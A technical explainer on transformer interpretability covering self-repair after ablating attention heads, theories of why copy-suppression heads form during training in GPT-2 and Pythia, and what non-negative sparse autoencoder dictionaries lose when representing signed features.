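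| | Head, before and after ablation | Later component, before and after | Total, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 1, then 0 | −0.7, then 0 | 0.3, then 0 |
| Takeover | 1, then 0 | 0, then 0.7 | 1, then 0.7 |

In both release and takeover, the logit falls by 0.3 and self-repair is 0.7. We can distinguish them only by looking at what the later component was contributing before the ablation. The model loses what little support the answer had left with release, but keeps most of that support with takeover.

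### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

When Wang and colleagues ablated GPT-2 small's name movers on the name task, the negative name movers lowered the correct name's score less, and several other heads copied the correct name more strongly. They called these other heads backup name movers.

The repair on this task is nearly complete. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three name movers lowered the average logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct effect of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the backup heads were also held at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so their response causes part of the repair.

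*The Hydra Effect* reported self-repair in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter member of DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The researchers ablated one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts and measured how the other layers' direct effects on the top token changed. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but DeepMind had trained this model without it.

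Late MLP layers responded too. In the intact model, they often lowered the top token's logit, but they lowered it less when the researchers ablated an attention layer that had been supporting that token. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Whether attention or the MLP layers responded more depended on where the damage was. After ablations in early layers, most of the response came from attention. After ablation of attention layer 23 of 32, almost all of it came from the MLP layers. A linear fit on that layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the response to its ablation. Self-repair in this part of the model therefore looks mostly like a release of suppression.

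### Why backup heads respond

The 39% of self-repair mentioned earlier for the name task comes from weaker copy suppression by heads 10.7 and 11.10. To calculate this share, McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers, measured how much each later head's contribution to the logit difference changed, and divided the two heads' combined change by the total.

The name movers normally inhibit the backup heads. Combining the name movers' OV matrices with the QK matrices of later heads shows that when a name mover copies "Mary", the backup heads attend less to "Mary" and the negative heads attend more. Ablating the name movers ends this inhibition, so the backup heads attend more to "Mary" and copy it. It also gives the negative heads less to suppress. Both responses involve less inhibition, but only the negative heads were writing against the answer before the ablation.

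The two groups also seem to respond to different signals. McDougall and colleagues removed the correct name's unembedding direction from the name movers' output where it feeds into the later heads' queries. This made little difference to most of the backup heads, so those heads must be responding to some other part of the output.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, backup heads began copying names when researchers gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Perhaps both groups respond to a signal that a name is needed, and the name movers usually cancel it before the backup heads can act. The backup heads also copy names in some ordinary text without any ablation, so they do more than replace ablated name movers.

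### Rescaling and anti-erasure neurons

Most of this evidence comes from narrow tasks, but *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* ablated individual heads on ordinary text in several model families. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, including some in the last layer of Pythia models. This was surprising because the attention and MLP blocks of a Pythia layer run in parallel, so no later component could respond to those heads.

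The only thing left to respond was LayerNorm's divisor, which is proportional to the length of the residual stream. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, which lowers the divisor and increases the logits that remain. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor afterwards, and no other component responds, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

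Suppose that the right token's logit is 15, that the head contributes 0.5 of it, and that S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21 instead of −0.5, so a 2% change in the divisor makes up for more than half of the loss.

The researchers examined one last-layer head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. LayerNorm's divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Across models, LayerNorm made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. The researchers limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 before averaging, and they advise treating the figure as rough.

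Another part of the repair comes from anti-erasure, in which neurons that had been cancelling the head's output cancel less of it. A few neurons can have a large effect. In the final MLP layer of Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons, the most helpful neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

Which neuron helps most depends on the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens studied. This variety would make sense if these are suppression neurons, because different suppression neurons lower different tokens. Anti-erasure explains only part of what happens even within this layer, since many other neurons changed slightly in both directions and their changes largely cancelled out.

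Self-repair also varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes there was almost none, and sometimes the correct token's logit rose after the ablation. The study concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

### Treating an ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does have one. An ordinary ablation compares a model with and without a component's normal output. This can't show whether a later component switches on when a signal disappears or was responding in proportion to the signal all along. To separate these possibilities, Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal's strength.

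Four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in only one detail. In each model, one or two neurons, called the core, were especially important. Swapping the core's activations between partners reduced the model's preference for the right verdict by 53 to 57%.

The dose, λ, says how much of the core's original signal remains. If the core neuron's activation is a on the statement being tested and a′ on its partner, a dose of λ sets the activation to

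(a + a′)/2 + λ(a − a′)/2

At a dose of 1, the neuron keeps its original activation, and at −1 it has its partner's activation. At 0 it is halfway between the two, so it no longer distinguishes true from false.

The researchers then measured what a later component contributes at each dose, using one intervention inside another:

1. Set the core to the chosen dose on the statement being tested, and to the mirror-image value on its partner.
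2. Record the later component's activation on the partner.
3. Insert that activation into the run on the original statement, and measure how much the preference for the right verdict falls.

The fall is the component's contribution, E. A positive value means that the component supports the right verdict, and a negative value means that it opposes it. Ahmad and colleagues propose that

E = own + γλ

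Here "own" is what the component contributes at a dose of zero, and γ is a fixed slope. A component with a positive slope is a relay, which passes on the core's signal. A component with a negative slope is a counterweight, whose contribution falls as the core's signal grows. Suppose a counterweight's own contribution is 0.4 and its slope is −1.

| Dose | State of the core | Counterweight's contribution |
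|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intact | −0.6 |
| 0 | Halfway between true and false | +0.4 |
| −1 | Swapped with its partner | +1.4 |

A study that compared only the first two rows would find that the component opposed the right answer before the ablation and supported it afterward, even though the component's wiring had not changed. A neuron in layer 38 of Gemma 2 9B behaves similarly. On true statements, its contribution rose from −1.42 in the intact model to +0.47 at a dose of −1.

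### How well the law holds

Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose output vectors strongly raise or lower words about truth or falsehood. The core could influence 81 of these components, and 68 of those had a slope reliably different from zero (52 counterweights and 16 relays). Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the threshold for significance.

The researchers fitted each line to doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at 0.5 and −0.5, where the lines explained 65 to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. This is good evidence against a sudden switch but weaker evidence for a straight line. The new doses lie between the old ones, and both a curve and simple interpolation between neighbouring measurements predicted the results better than the line did. Beyond a dose of −1, most responses level off and the law no longer holds.

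The slopes also have some basis in the weights. For each component, the researchers measured how closely the direction the core writes matches the directions the component reads. Closer matches tended to go with steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The match does not indicate whether the slope is positive or negative. It also correlates about as well with the component's contribution in the intact model, so this is weak evidence that the weights predict the slope specifically.

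On the name task in GPT-2 small, the researchers used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and examined the published circuit's ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, all as counterweights. Of these, head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Five of the other six were backup name movers.

Two of the remaining heads hardly responded. The third, head 11.10, responded nonlinearly, apparently because it receives the core's signal largely through head 10.7. When the researchers swapped head 10.7 along with the core, head 11.10's response became nearly linear and almost four times as steep.

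### One law, several mechanisms

A component can have a negative slope without suppressing the answer. Suppose a backup head contributes 0.3 on its own and has a slope of −0.1. It contributes 0.2 in the intact model, 0.3 at a dose of zero and 0.4 at −1, so it supports the answer throughout. The backup heads that Gong and colleagues studied resemble this case, since they already contributed 0.57 before anyone removed the name movers. Their response also grew as the researchers removed more name movers, which fits a gradual law better than a mechanism that switches on only after damage.

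The law therefore describes how a component's contribution changes, but not why. A head that suppresses a word and a head that the name movers inhibit can both be counterweights. This removes much of the apparent conflict with McDougall and colleagues, who explained why the two groups respond as they do.

Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling could explain at most 4.5% of the change in the three components they checked. It also could never turn opposition into support, because multiplying by a positive number doesn't change a sign. But their intervention swaps the core's signal, which doesn't generally shorten the residual stream the way deleting a head does. They accept that rescaling can still matter in ordinary ablations, so their result is compatible with the earlier estimate of around 30%.

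In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured release, backup and rescaling together. They ablated the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that contributed most to retrieving the right name, and other parts of the model restored 0.97 logits. Weaker copy suppression accounted for 0.32 logits, changes in all other heads and MLP layers for 0.51, and rescaling for the remaining 0.14 or so. Release therefore accounted for about a third of the self-repair in this model.

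In Pythia-410M, the researchers also hid the retrieval heads' output from selected later heads while leaving it visible to everything else. The copy-suppressing heads then lowered the right name's score less, as expected if they respond directly to that output. The backup heads hardly changed, although they had contributed more when the retrieval heads were fully ablated, so their response to ablation must depend on other components that the retrieval heads influence.

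Release also seems to matter less in larger models. The table compares the smallest and largest Pythia models in the study, after ablations that removed 0.5 logits of support for the right name.

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy suppression of the right name in the intact model | 1.1 logits | 0.2 logits |
| Share of the lost support that weaker suppression offset | About 73% | Just over 10% |
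| Final change in the logit difference | +0.05 | −0.38 |

Gupta and colleagues counted only two copy-suppressing heads in each model. If larger models spread suppression over more heads, some of the repair that comes from releasing suppression would appear as backup instead. That would not explain why total repair was so much smaller in the largest model.

Backup heads were still active there. In a separate test that removed about 0.85 logits, preventing them from responding increased the loss from 0.58 to 0.88. The net change in the direct effects of all potential backup heads was only 0.07, possibly because some of their responses cancelled out.

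The dose law needs wider testing. Most of its support comes from one true-or-false task, measured at a single token, and the researchers selected components with readable vocabulary. That selection may explain the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays. The law also doesn't rule out components that are unconnected to the core's signal in the intact model and become active only after an ablation. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that finding such a component would contradict their broader claim that self-repair comes from existing couplings.

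### What this means for importance scores

Researchers often judge a component's importance by how much the output changes when they ablate it. In the Chinchilla model, ablating a layer usually changed the top token's logit by less than the layer's direct effect on it, and in most layers the two measures were poorly correlated. A small change can mean that a component did little, or that it did a lot and other components compensated for its loss.

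Testing one component at a time can understate the importance of both a component and its backup. Ablating only the name movers makes them look less important than they are because the backup heads compensate, and the backup heads look unimportant when ablated alone because the name movers are still intact. On the name task, ablating both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

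Gong and colleagues find backup heads by ablating each head twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers already removed, and ranking the heads by how much their effect grows. This ranked a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that caused similar damage, the figure dropped to 40%, slightly worse than chance. This suggests that the method detects backups for the name movers in particular, rather than heads that react to any damage.

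The type of ablation also affects the dose, so two studies of the same component can measure different amounts of self-repair. Suppose that a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Replacing the 5 with the average of the two gives a dose of 0, while replacing it with zero gives −1.5, past the −1 of a complete swap. Resample ablation may give a dose near 1 or near −1, depending on whether the replacement comes from a true or a false statement. Mean ablation of name mover 9.6 gave a typical dose of about zero, but for 40% of the sentence pairs the dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1, where the law holds.

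Ablation is still useful for finding circuits. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, and self-repair is usually incomplete, so the most important ones still stand out. Researchers are more likely to wrongly include or leave out borderline components. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* recommends either holding LayerNorm's divisor fixed or avoiding zero ablation. Comparing a component's direct effect with the full effect of ablating it also helps, because a large gap shows that later components have changed the outcome.

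Self-repair can also hide unintended damage, such as the damage from storing a model's weights at lower precision, which companies often do to make the model cheaper to run. When Gupta and colleagues reduced the weights of important retrieval heads to 4 bits, about 55% of the lost support showed up as a smaller logit difference in Pythia-410M, compared with 91% in Pythia-12B. A test on the small model could therefore make this kind of compression look safer than it would be in the large one.

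## Why does training produce parts that work against the model's own predictions?

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss, and head 10.7 slightly lowers the loss of GPT-2 small. That explains why such a head would survive once it exists, but not why it forms. If earlier heads copy a word too strongly, training could weaken them instead of building another head to subtract what they add. McDougall and colleagues left the question open, noting that a head may form for one reason and turn out to be useful for another. For example, head 10.7 also suppresses words related to the one it attends to, and it may have started doing so only after it formed.

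### Limiting overconfidence

McDougall and colleagues suggest that negative heads may form to hold back very confident predictions, because more confidence in them can raise the average loss. For example, raising the probability of "love" from 98% to 99% lowers the loss by only 0.01 if "love" is right. If another word is right, its probability halves and the loss rises by 0.69. The change therefore lowers the average loss only if "love" is right more than about 98.6% of the time.

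Head 10.7 makes GPT-2 small less confident. Comparing the model's predictions with and without each head's direct contribution to the logits shows that most heads lower the entropy of the predictions, but head 10.7 and other negative heads, such as 11.10, raise it.

The researchers also measured calibration. In a well-calibrated model, tokens given a 70% probability are correct 70% of the time. By the researchers' measure, head 10.7 reduces overconfidence, while most other heads increase it. The paper also reports that removing the head's direct effect turns the model from overconfident to underconfident. This seems to conflict with the first result, because removing a head that reduces overconfidence should make a model more overconfident. The paper probably reversed the two states. Either way, this one head's effect is large enough to determine whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

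McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on confidence could still be a side effect. Lowering the score of a leading word tends to raise entropy, whatever the reason for lowering it. Entropy neurons also give a model a way to reduce its confidence in all words at once, so this theory doesn't by itself explain why head 10.7 acts only on words from the context. The model may be overconfident specifically about copied words, but then the theory is hard to distinguish from the idea that the head corrects bad copying. The researchers propose examining checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from when the head is just forming, to see whether the words it suppresses already had very high probabilities.

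### Tied embeddings and dropout

GPT-2 has tied embeddings (one matrix for both embedding and unembedding), so each token's starting vector favours an immediate repeat of that token. A negative head might form to cancel that prediction.

There is some evidence that tying shapes the matrix in this way. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* that tied matrices resemble the unembeddings of comparable untied models more than those models' input embeddings. Training signals from the output seem to cause this bias by dominating early in training, since strengthening the input signals reduced it. Early layers in tied models also contribute less effectively to the residual stream.

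However, in the GPT-2-sized model that Oskin trained, little of this self-prediction remained after one layer, and head 10.7 responds mainly to the word the model is predicting, not the word it has just read. The theory might still apply if the head began by cancelling self-copying and changed its role later. McDougall and colleagues suggest checking whether tokens attend mostly to themselves in this head early in training.

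Pythia models have neither tied embeddings nor dropout but still show a weaker form of copy suppression, so neither feature is necessary for it. The strongest negative heads that McDougall and colleagues found were in GPT-2 small and Stanford's retrained versions of GPT-2, all of which have tied embeddings. Tying may strengthen the behaviour, but Pythia differs from GPT-2 in other ways that could also explain the gap. Tying is still standard in many small and medium-sized models, including Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3, according to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), while larger ones such as DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B use separate matrices.

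Dropout could favour negative heads because they reduce the effect of switching off a head that copies. But a negative head compensates only by suppressing less, so it can restore no more than it was suppressing. Dropout would therefore better explain backup heads, though even that explanation is incomplete, since the Chinchilla model showed self-repair without dropout.

### Cancelling interference between features

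In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so some of the features' directions have to overlap. When one feature is active, features that overlap with it seem partly active too, and inhibition can cancel this interference.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes a case small enough to work through by hand. The researchers trained networks with one hidden layer to output the absolute value of every input. This takes two neurons per input, because

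|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Some networks had 100 inputs and only 40 neurons. When each input was almost always zero, the networks used the same neurons for several inputs.

In one network, the researchers found neurons that treated two inputs unequally. Suppose that such a neuron reads inputs a and b with weights of 2 and −1/2, and writes to their outputs with weights of 1/2 and 2. Its activation is

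ReLU(2a − b/2)

If only a is active, with a value of 1, the neuron's activation is 2. It correctly adds 1 to a's output, but also adds 4 to b's output, which should be zero. When b is −1 and a is zero, the neuron correctly adds 1 to b's output and interferes only slightly with a's, adding 0.25.

A second neuron reduces the large error by strongly inhibiting b's output when a is positive. In the table's hypothetical example, this neuron subtracts 5 when a is 1.

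| Input a | Input b | b's output without inhibition | b's output with inhibition | Right output for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, subtracting 5 from 4 gives −1, which the final ReLU turns into zero. Subtracting too much therefore does no harm unless b is also active, as in the last row. The two are rarely active together when most inputs are zero.

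So training can produce inhibition for this reason, at least in a toy network. The explanation fits head 10.7 less well, because that head lowers the scores of words the model has reason to predict, rather than words that only seem active because of overlap. It may better explain inhibition between features. Researchers also disagree about what the toy networks established. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) says that computation in superposition is still poorly understood and that, until very recently, no toy model had developed it through training.

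Superposition can also create inhibition that serves no purpose. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) repeated the absolute-value experiment with six inputs and progressively fewer neurons. As the number of neurons fell, unrelated inputs increasingly excited or inhibited each output. A negative weight between two features may therefore be interference itself rather than a way to cancel it. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider interference weights a central obstacle to explaining a whole model rather than its behaviour on one prompt.

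### Correcting crude copying

Once a text has mentioned "cocaine", the word is more likely to appear again. McDougall and colleagues suggest that some attention heads may learn to copy such words before the model has learned when copying is appropriate, and that negative heads then form to correct the copying heads.

This theory explains why head 10.7 mostly doesn't suppress function words. An earlier "of" gives little information about whether the word will appear again, so there is no crude copying to correct. The other two theories that McDougall and colleagues propose explain it equally well. Function words have shorter vectors in GPT-2 small's unembedding, which may make the model less confident about them and also limits how strongly they predict themselves.

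Timing is more informative, because if suppression corrects copying, it should not appear before copying does. Tigges and colleagues tracked both over the 300 billion tokens of Pythia's training. At each checkpoint, they found the circuit for the name task and scored how strongly its heads behaved like name movers or copy suppressors. Name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens at every model size. Copy suppression appeared over the same period, though its speed and strength varied more.

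The heads did not always keep their roles. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Another head, which predicted the next item in sequences such as the days of the week, lost that role near the end of training just as a different head took it over. Performance held steady, and name movers and copy suppressors together continued to account for more than 70% of the direct effects that Tigges and colleagues measured on the name task. Training seems to produce the same functions more consistently than it assigns them to particular heads, so how one head in a finished model arose may explain little about why the model suppresses words at all.

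### When Pythia prefers the wrong name

Dahiya and Blondin looked more closely at the period when these heads form. They measured how often each Pythia model scored the right name above the repeated one, which would happen half the time by chance. Accuracy began near 50%, fell well below it and then rose almost to 100%. The lowest point was 31.7% in the 160-million-parameter model, 29.3% in the 410-million-parameter model and 36.3% in the 1-billion-parameter model.

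The models were not getting worse in general. In the smallest one, the loss on a fixed sample of text fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000, when accuracy on names was lowest, and to 2.68 by step 10,000. The dip also appeared in nine other training runs that varied the random seed, the order of the data or the starting weights, with accuracy falling to an average low of 27.7%. It persisted with new names and new sentence templates.

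To find the cause, the researchers looked for heads that made the preference worse. They selected these heads on one set of prompts and tested them on another, replacing each head's output at the final word with its average output on sentences where no name repeats. This raised the logit difference by 0.80 in the smallest model, 0.29 in the middle one and 0.38 in the largest.

A second test showed that the heads were copying the particular name they read. The researchers changed only what the heads read at the first mention of the repeated name, substituting another name. In the smallest model, the repeated name's logit fell by 2.03 and the substituted name's rose by 2.26.

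At the low point in the 160-million-parameter model, the head that would later do most to suppress the repeated name was almost inactive. It gave the name's second mention 0.9% of its attention and barely lowered the name's score. A thousand steps later, it gave the second mention 85% of its attention, and the model had begun to recover. The corresponding heads in the two larger models gave the second mention 6.2% and 1.4% of their attention at the low point.

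In the smallest Pythia model, the low point came after roughly 4 billion tokens and the suppressing head became active by about 6 billion (at about 2.1 million tokens per step). Both fall within the period when Tigges and colleagues saw the two kinds of head appear, but Dahiya and Blondin could see that harmful copying came first. In a separately trained 160-million-parameter model with more frequent checkpoints, a set of copying heads was clearly harmful by step 1,800, while a set of suppressing heads was not clearly helpful until step 6,000.

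The dip is also relevant to the overconfidence theory. At the low point, the smallest model gave the repeated name an average probability of 2.4% and the right name 1.2%, and its top prediction was neither name on almost 99% of prompts. So suppression became useful on this task long before the model was close to certain of the wrong name. However, the heads may have formed because of their effect on other text.

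### Giving a young model the mature head

Dahiya and Blondin next tested whether the suppressing head's later development could explain the recovery. They copied the head's weights from the end of training into the same head at the low point and left the rest of the model unchanged.

| Pythia model | Logit difference at the low point | With the mature head | At the end of training | Share of the gap closed | Accuracy with the mature head |
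|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | −0.75 | 0.85 | 3.79 | 35% | 69% |
| 410M | −0.70 | 1.88 | 3.09 | 68% | 89% |
| 1B | −0.54 | 0.98 | 3.23 | 41% | 81% |

Moving one mature head into each young model was enough to make the model prefer the right name on average. Mature weights do not have this effect in general, since moving eight other heads at once closed between −5% and 11% of the gap. In the smallest model, multiplying the young head's output by 16 raised accuracy only to 36%, so the young head was not simply a weaker version of the mature one.

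The rest of the gap depends on other components. In the 410-million-parameter model, adding the mature weights of eight heads that promote the right name raised the share of the gap closed from 68% to 88%. At the end of training, models without the suppressing head still scored the right name above the repeated one on 78 to 99% of prompts, so other parts of the network can also rule out the repeated name.

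### Other models, and the question of cause

Two of Stanford's GPT-2 models developed in a similar order. At step 1,500, both preferred the repeated name. Replacing the first MLP block's output with what it would be if no name repeated raised the logit difference by 1.12 in one model and 1.47 in the other. Ablating the head that would later suppress the name (10.10 in one model, 10.7 in the other) changed almost nothing. By the end of training, the block's information about the repetition, which had been harmful at step 1,500, had become essential. Replacing the block's output now lowered the logit difference by more than 4 in both models, and ablating the suppressing head lowered it by 1.93 and 1.51.

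OLMo-1B, from a third model family, was right 43.7% of the time at an early checkpoint. Replacing the residual stream at the second mention of the repeated name with the one from a prompt without the repetition helped slightly at that checkpoint (+0.04) but hurt greatly at the end of training (−5.14). Dahiya and Blondin did not trace individual copying and suppressing heads in OLMo, and they claim the full account only for the three Pythia models.

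Suppression may develop after copying because it becomes useful only once copying has given the model a wrong candidate to suppress, as the theory of crude copying predicts. But the order could also come from the training data, if copying is simply easier to learn. Moving a mature suppression head into a model at an earlier stage of training shows that the head would have helped, but not that the harm done by copying made it develop. To settle this, researchers would have to change the data, or alter how copying develops during training, and see whether suppression still forms.

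Changing the data is much easier in a very small model. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a model with one layer and two attention heads to sort lists of ten numbers between 0 and 50. When neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists were 4.7 apart on average, the heads split the range of numbers between them, and each copied the numbers in its part. When the average gap was 2.2, one head gradually copied fewer numbers and then began to suppress copying.

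Whether a suppressing head formed therefore depended on the data. Unlike head 10.7, this head works in the same layer as the copying head, so it can't respond to that head's predictions. It also makes the model more confident rather than less. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that suppression adjusts confidence in whichever direction helps, lowering it where copying is often wrong, as in GPT-2, and raising it where copying is nearly always right, as in sorting.

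## What do non-negative feature dictionaries lose?

In most of the feature dictionaries that researchers use, a latent's activation cannot fall below zero. These dictionaries can still represent opposite directions and suppression, which matters because language models compute partly by subtraction. However, they don't record how far below zero a latent was pushed. No dictionary, even one that allows negative activations, can recover signals that cancelled before the point in the model where it is applied.

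### From activations to latents and back

A sparse autoencoder compares the model's activation vector x with one encoder direction per latent, which gives each latent a pre-activation. An activation function sets most of these to zero, and a decoder adds up the directions of the remaining latents. In the notation of *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026),

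z = W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc

a = Act(z)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Here z holds the pre-activations, a the activations and x̂ the reconstruction, and the b terms are biases. With the ReLU activation function, training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ_i a_i

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, is a penalty that keeps most activations at zero. A transcoder has the same parts, but it approximates an MLP block's output instead of x.

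Three activation functions are common. ReLU sets negative pre-activations to zero. JumpReLU also sets positive ones below a threshold to zero. TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero, along with any of the k that are negative. It needs no sparsity penalty because k limits how many latents are active. The table applies all three functions to five hypothetical latents.

| Pre-activation | ReLU | JumpReLU, threshold 1 | TopK, k = 1 |
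|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Sparsity does not require non-negativity

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, derived each of these functions from a sparsity penalty combined with a separate rule against negative activations. They started from sparse coding, an older problem in which one has a set of directions D and a bias b, and looks for the activations a that minimise

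½ |x − (Da + b)|² + λ R(a)

The penalty R grows as more latents become active. A standard method alternates between improving the reconstruction and accounting for the penalty. Starting from a = 0, one reconstruction step gives Dᵀ(x − b), the dot product of each direction with the centred input. If trained weights and biases replace the fixed ones, these are the pre-activations z of a sparse autoencoder. The penalty step then replaces z with the vector v that minimises

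½ |v − z|² + λ R(v)

This vector stays close to z while keeping the penalty low. The result depends on the penalty and on whether v may be negative.

| Penalty | If activations cannot be negative | If they can |
|---|---|---|
| Total size of the activations | Subtract λ, then replace negative values with zero (ReLU, when λ = 0) | Move every value towards zero by λ |
| Number of active latents | Keep values of at least √(2λ) (JumpReLU) | Keep values at least √(2λ) from zero |
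| No more than k active latents | Keep the k largest, if positive (TopK) | Keep the k furthest from zero |

Dropping a latent adds z²/2 to the error, while keeping it adds λ to the penalty, so a latent is worth keeping when z is at least √(2λ), the threshold in the second row. By the same reasoning, a latent at −8 would be more worth keeping than one at 6, and only the rule against negative values removes it. Zhu and colleagues drop this rule in their own design, which uses the last entry in the table.

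The first row also explains the shrinkage that researchers call feature suppression. If λ is 0.5, a pre-activation of 6 becomes 5.5, whereas JumpReLU leaves it at 6. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) describes fixing this by freezing the encoder and retraining the decoder and a scaling factor without the penalty.

A single step only approximates the solution to the sparse coding problem, so the encoder needs trained weights. The derivation doesn't explain why researchers wanted non-negative activations.

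### Why researchers chose non-negative activations

Work on sparse autoencoders commonly assumes that a model's activation vector is a bias plus a sum of feature directions with non-negative coefficients, as Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) point out in *Beyond a Bag of Features*. One reason for requiring non-negative coefficients is that the amount of a feature present has a natural minimum of zero. Neurons in networks that use ReLU already have this minimum, and biological neurons are roughly similar because they cannot fire at a negative rate.

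Another reason for using non-negative features comes from work on images and text. *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization* (Lee and Seung, 1999) approximated a table of non-negative data, such as the pixel values of faces, as a product of two non-negative matrices. Because nothing could be subtracted, the method learned parts of faces that add up to a whole. Methods that allow subtraction tend to learn patterns that cover the entire face and partly cancel one another.

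Signed codes have an equally long history. Olshausen and Field's 1996 sparse coding of natural images let each coefficient be positive or negative. Many of the patterns it learned resemble edges, and a negative coefficient swaps the light and dark sides, so one pattern covers both cases.

Non-negative activations are also easier to label. A latent that can take either sign needs a description for each sign, and the two descriptions may be unrelated. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) found that the positive and negative activations of a signed latent rarely had meanings that people could name as opposites.

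Lee and Seung's argument applies only partly to sparse autoencoders. Their method makes both the activations and the learned parts non-negative, so one part can never cancel another. A sparse autoencoder restricts only the activations, so its directions can point anywhere and one active latent can subtract from what another adds.

### Opposite directions take two latents

Suppose that a model represents a quantity α along a direction d, and that α can be positive or negative. A non-negative dictionary can represent it exactly with two latents, because

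αd = max(α, 0) d + max(−α, 0) (−d)

If α is −3, the latent for d is off and the latent for −d has an activation of 3. Only one of the two is active at a time, so the split needn't increase the number of active latents. It does take up an extra place in the dictionary. If a non-negative dictionary needs H latents and a share p of the features come in opposite pairs, Wieciech and colleagues calculate that a signed one needs only

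H (1 − p/2)

With 10,000 latents and 20% of the features in pairs, the saving is 1,000 latents.

Trained dictionaries do contain pairs of latents that point in nearly opposite directions. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents active on more than 10% of tokens. They looked for a partner for each latent and multiplied the cosine similarity of the two encoder directions by that of the two decoder directions. Exact opposites score (−1) × (−1) = 1. Near-duplicates would also score close to 1, but they found none. Most of these frequently active latents scored above 0.9, particularly those active on more than 30% of tokens. The pattern appeared in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, and with both TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries.

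The pairs seem to reflect something in the model. Sun and colleagues removed the directions of the frequently active latents from Gemma's activations and trained a new dictionary on the rest. The new dictionary had far fewer frequently active latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of other latents did not have this effect.

Splitting a line into two latents can make it harder to interpret. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, latents 7541 and 2009 form an opposite pair. In one text, the first seemed to respond to facts about a casino and the second to the search for a buyer, while in another they seemed to respond to healthcare and a press conference. The researchers pushed the model's activations towards one latent or the other and asked a second language model which latent's examples the resulting text resembled. The answer was unclear in 4% of cases when the examples came from the same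 text, and in 71% when they came from other texts. The line may track which of two topics is current, whatever the topics are. Someone who labelled the latents separately could easily miss this.

Zhu and colleagues are right that non-negative activations split a two-sided concept across two latents, but both sides remain available if the dictionary has learned both.

### When the input is itself a difference

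The second latent may be missing when researchers apply a dictionary to a kind of vector it was not trained on. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, tested this with a steering vector, which is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They computed it from 340 pairs of prompts, as the average difference between Gemma 2 2B's activations on answers that accept correction and on answers that don't.

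Of the latents active on either kind of prompt, 51.2% were more active on the answers that don't accept correction. The steering vector should therefore have negative amounts of these features, but a non-negative dictionary can only give them an activation of zero.

A non-negative dictionary can also activate an unrelated latent when it decomposes a steering vector. Latent 14004 was strongly active on the answers that don't accept correction, so the steering vector pointed against it. Latent 3517 was rarely active on either kind of prompt, but its direction was nearly opposite to that of 14004 (cosine −0.82). The dictionary gave 14004 an activation of zero and activated 3517. The vector therefore appears to add feature 3517, when it more plausibly removes feature 14004.

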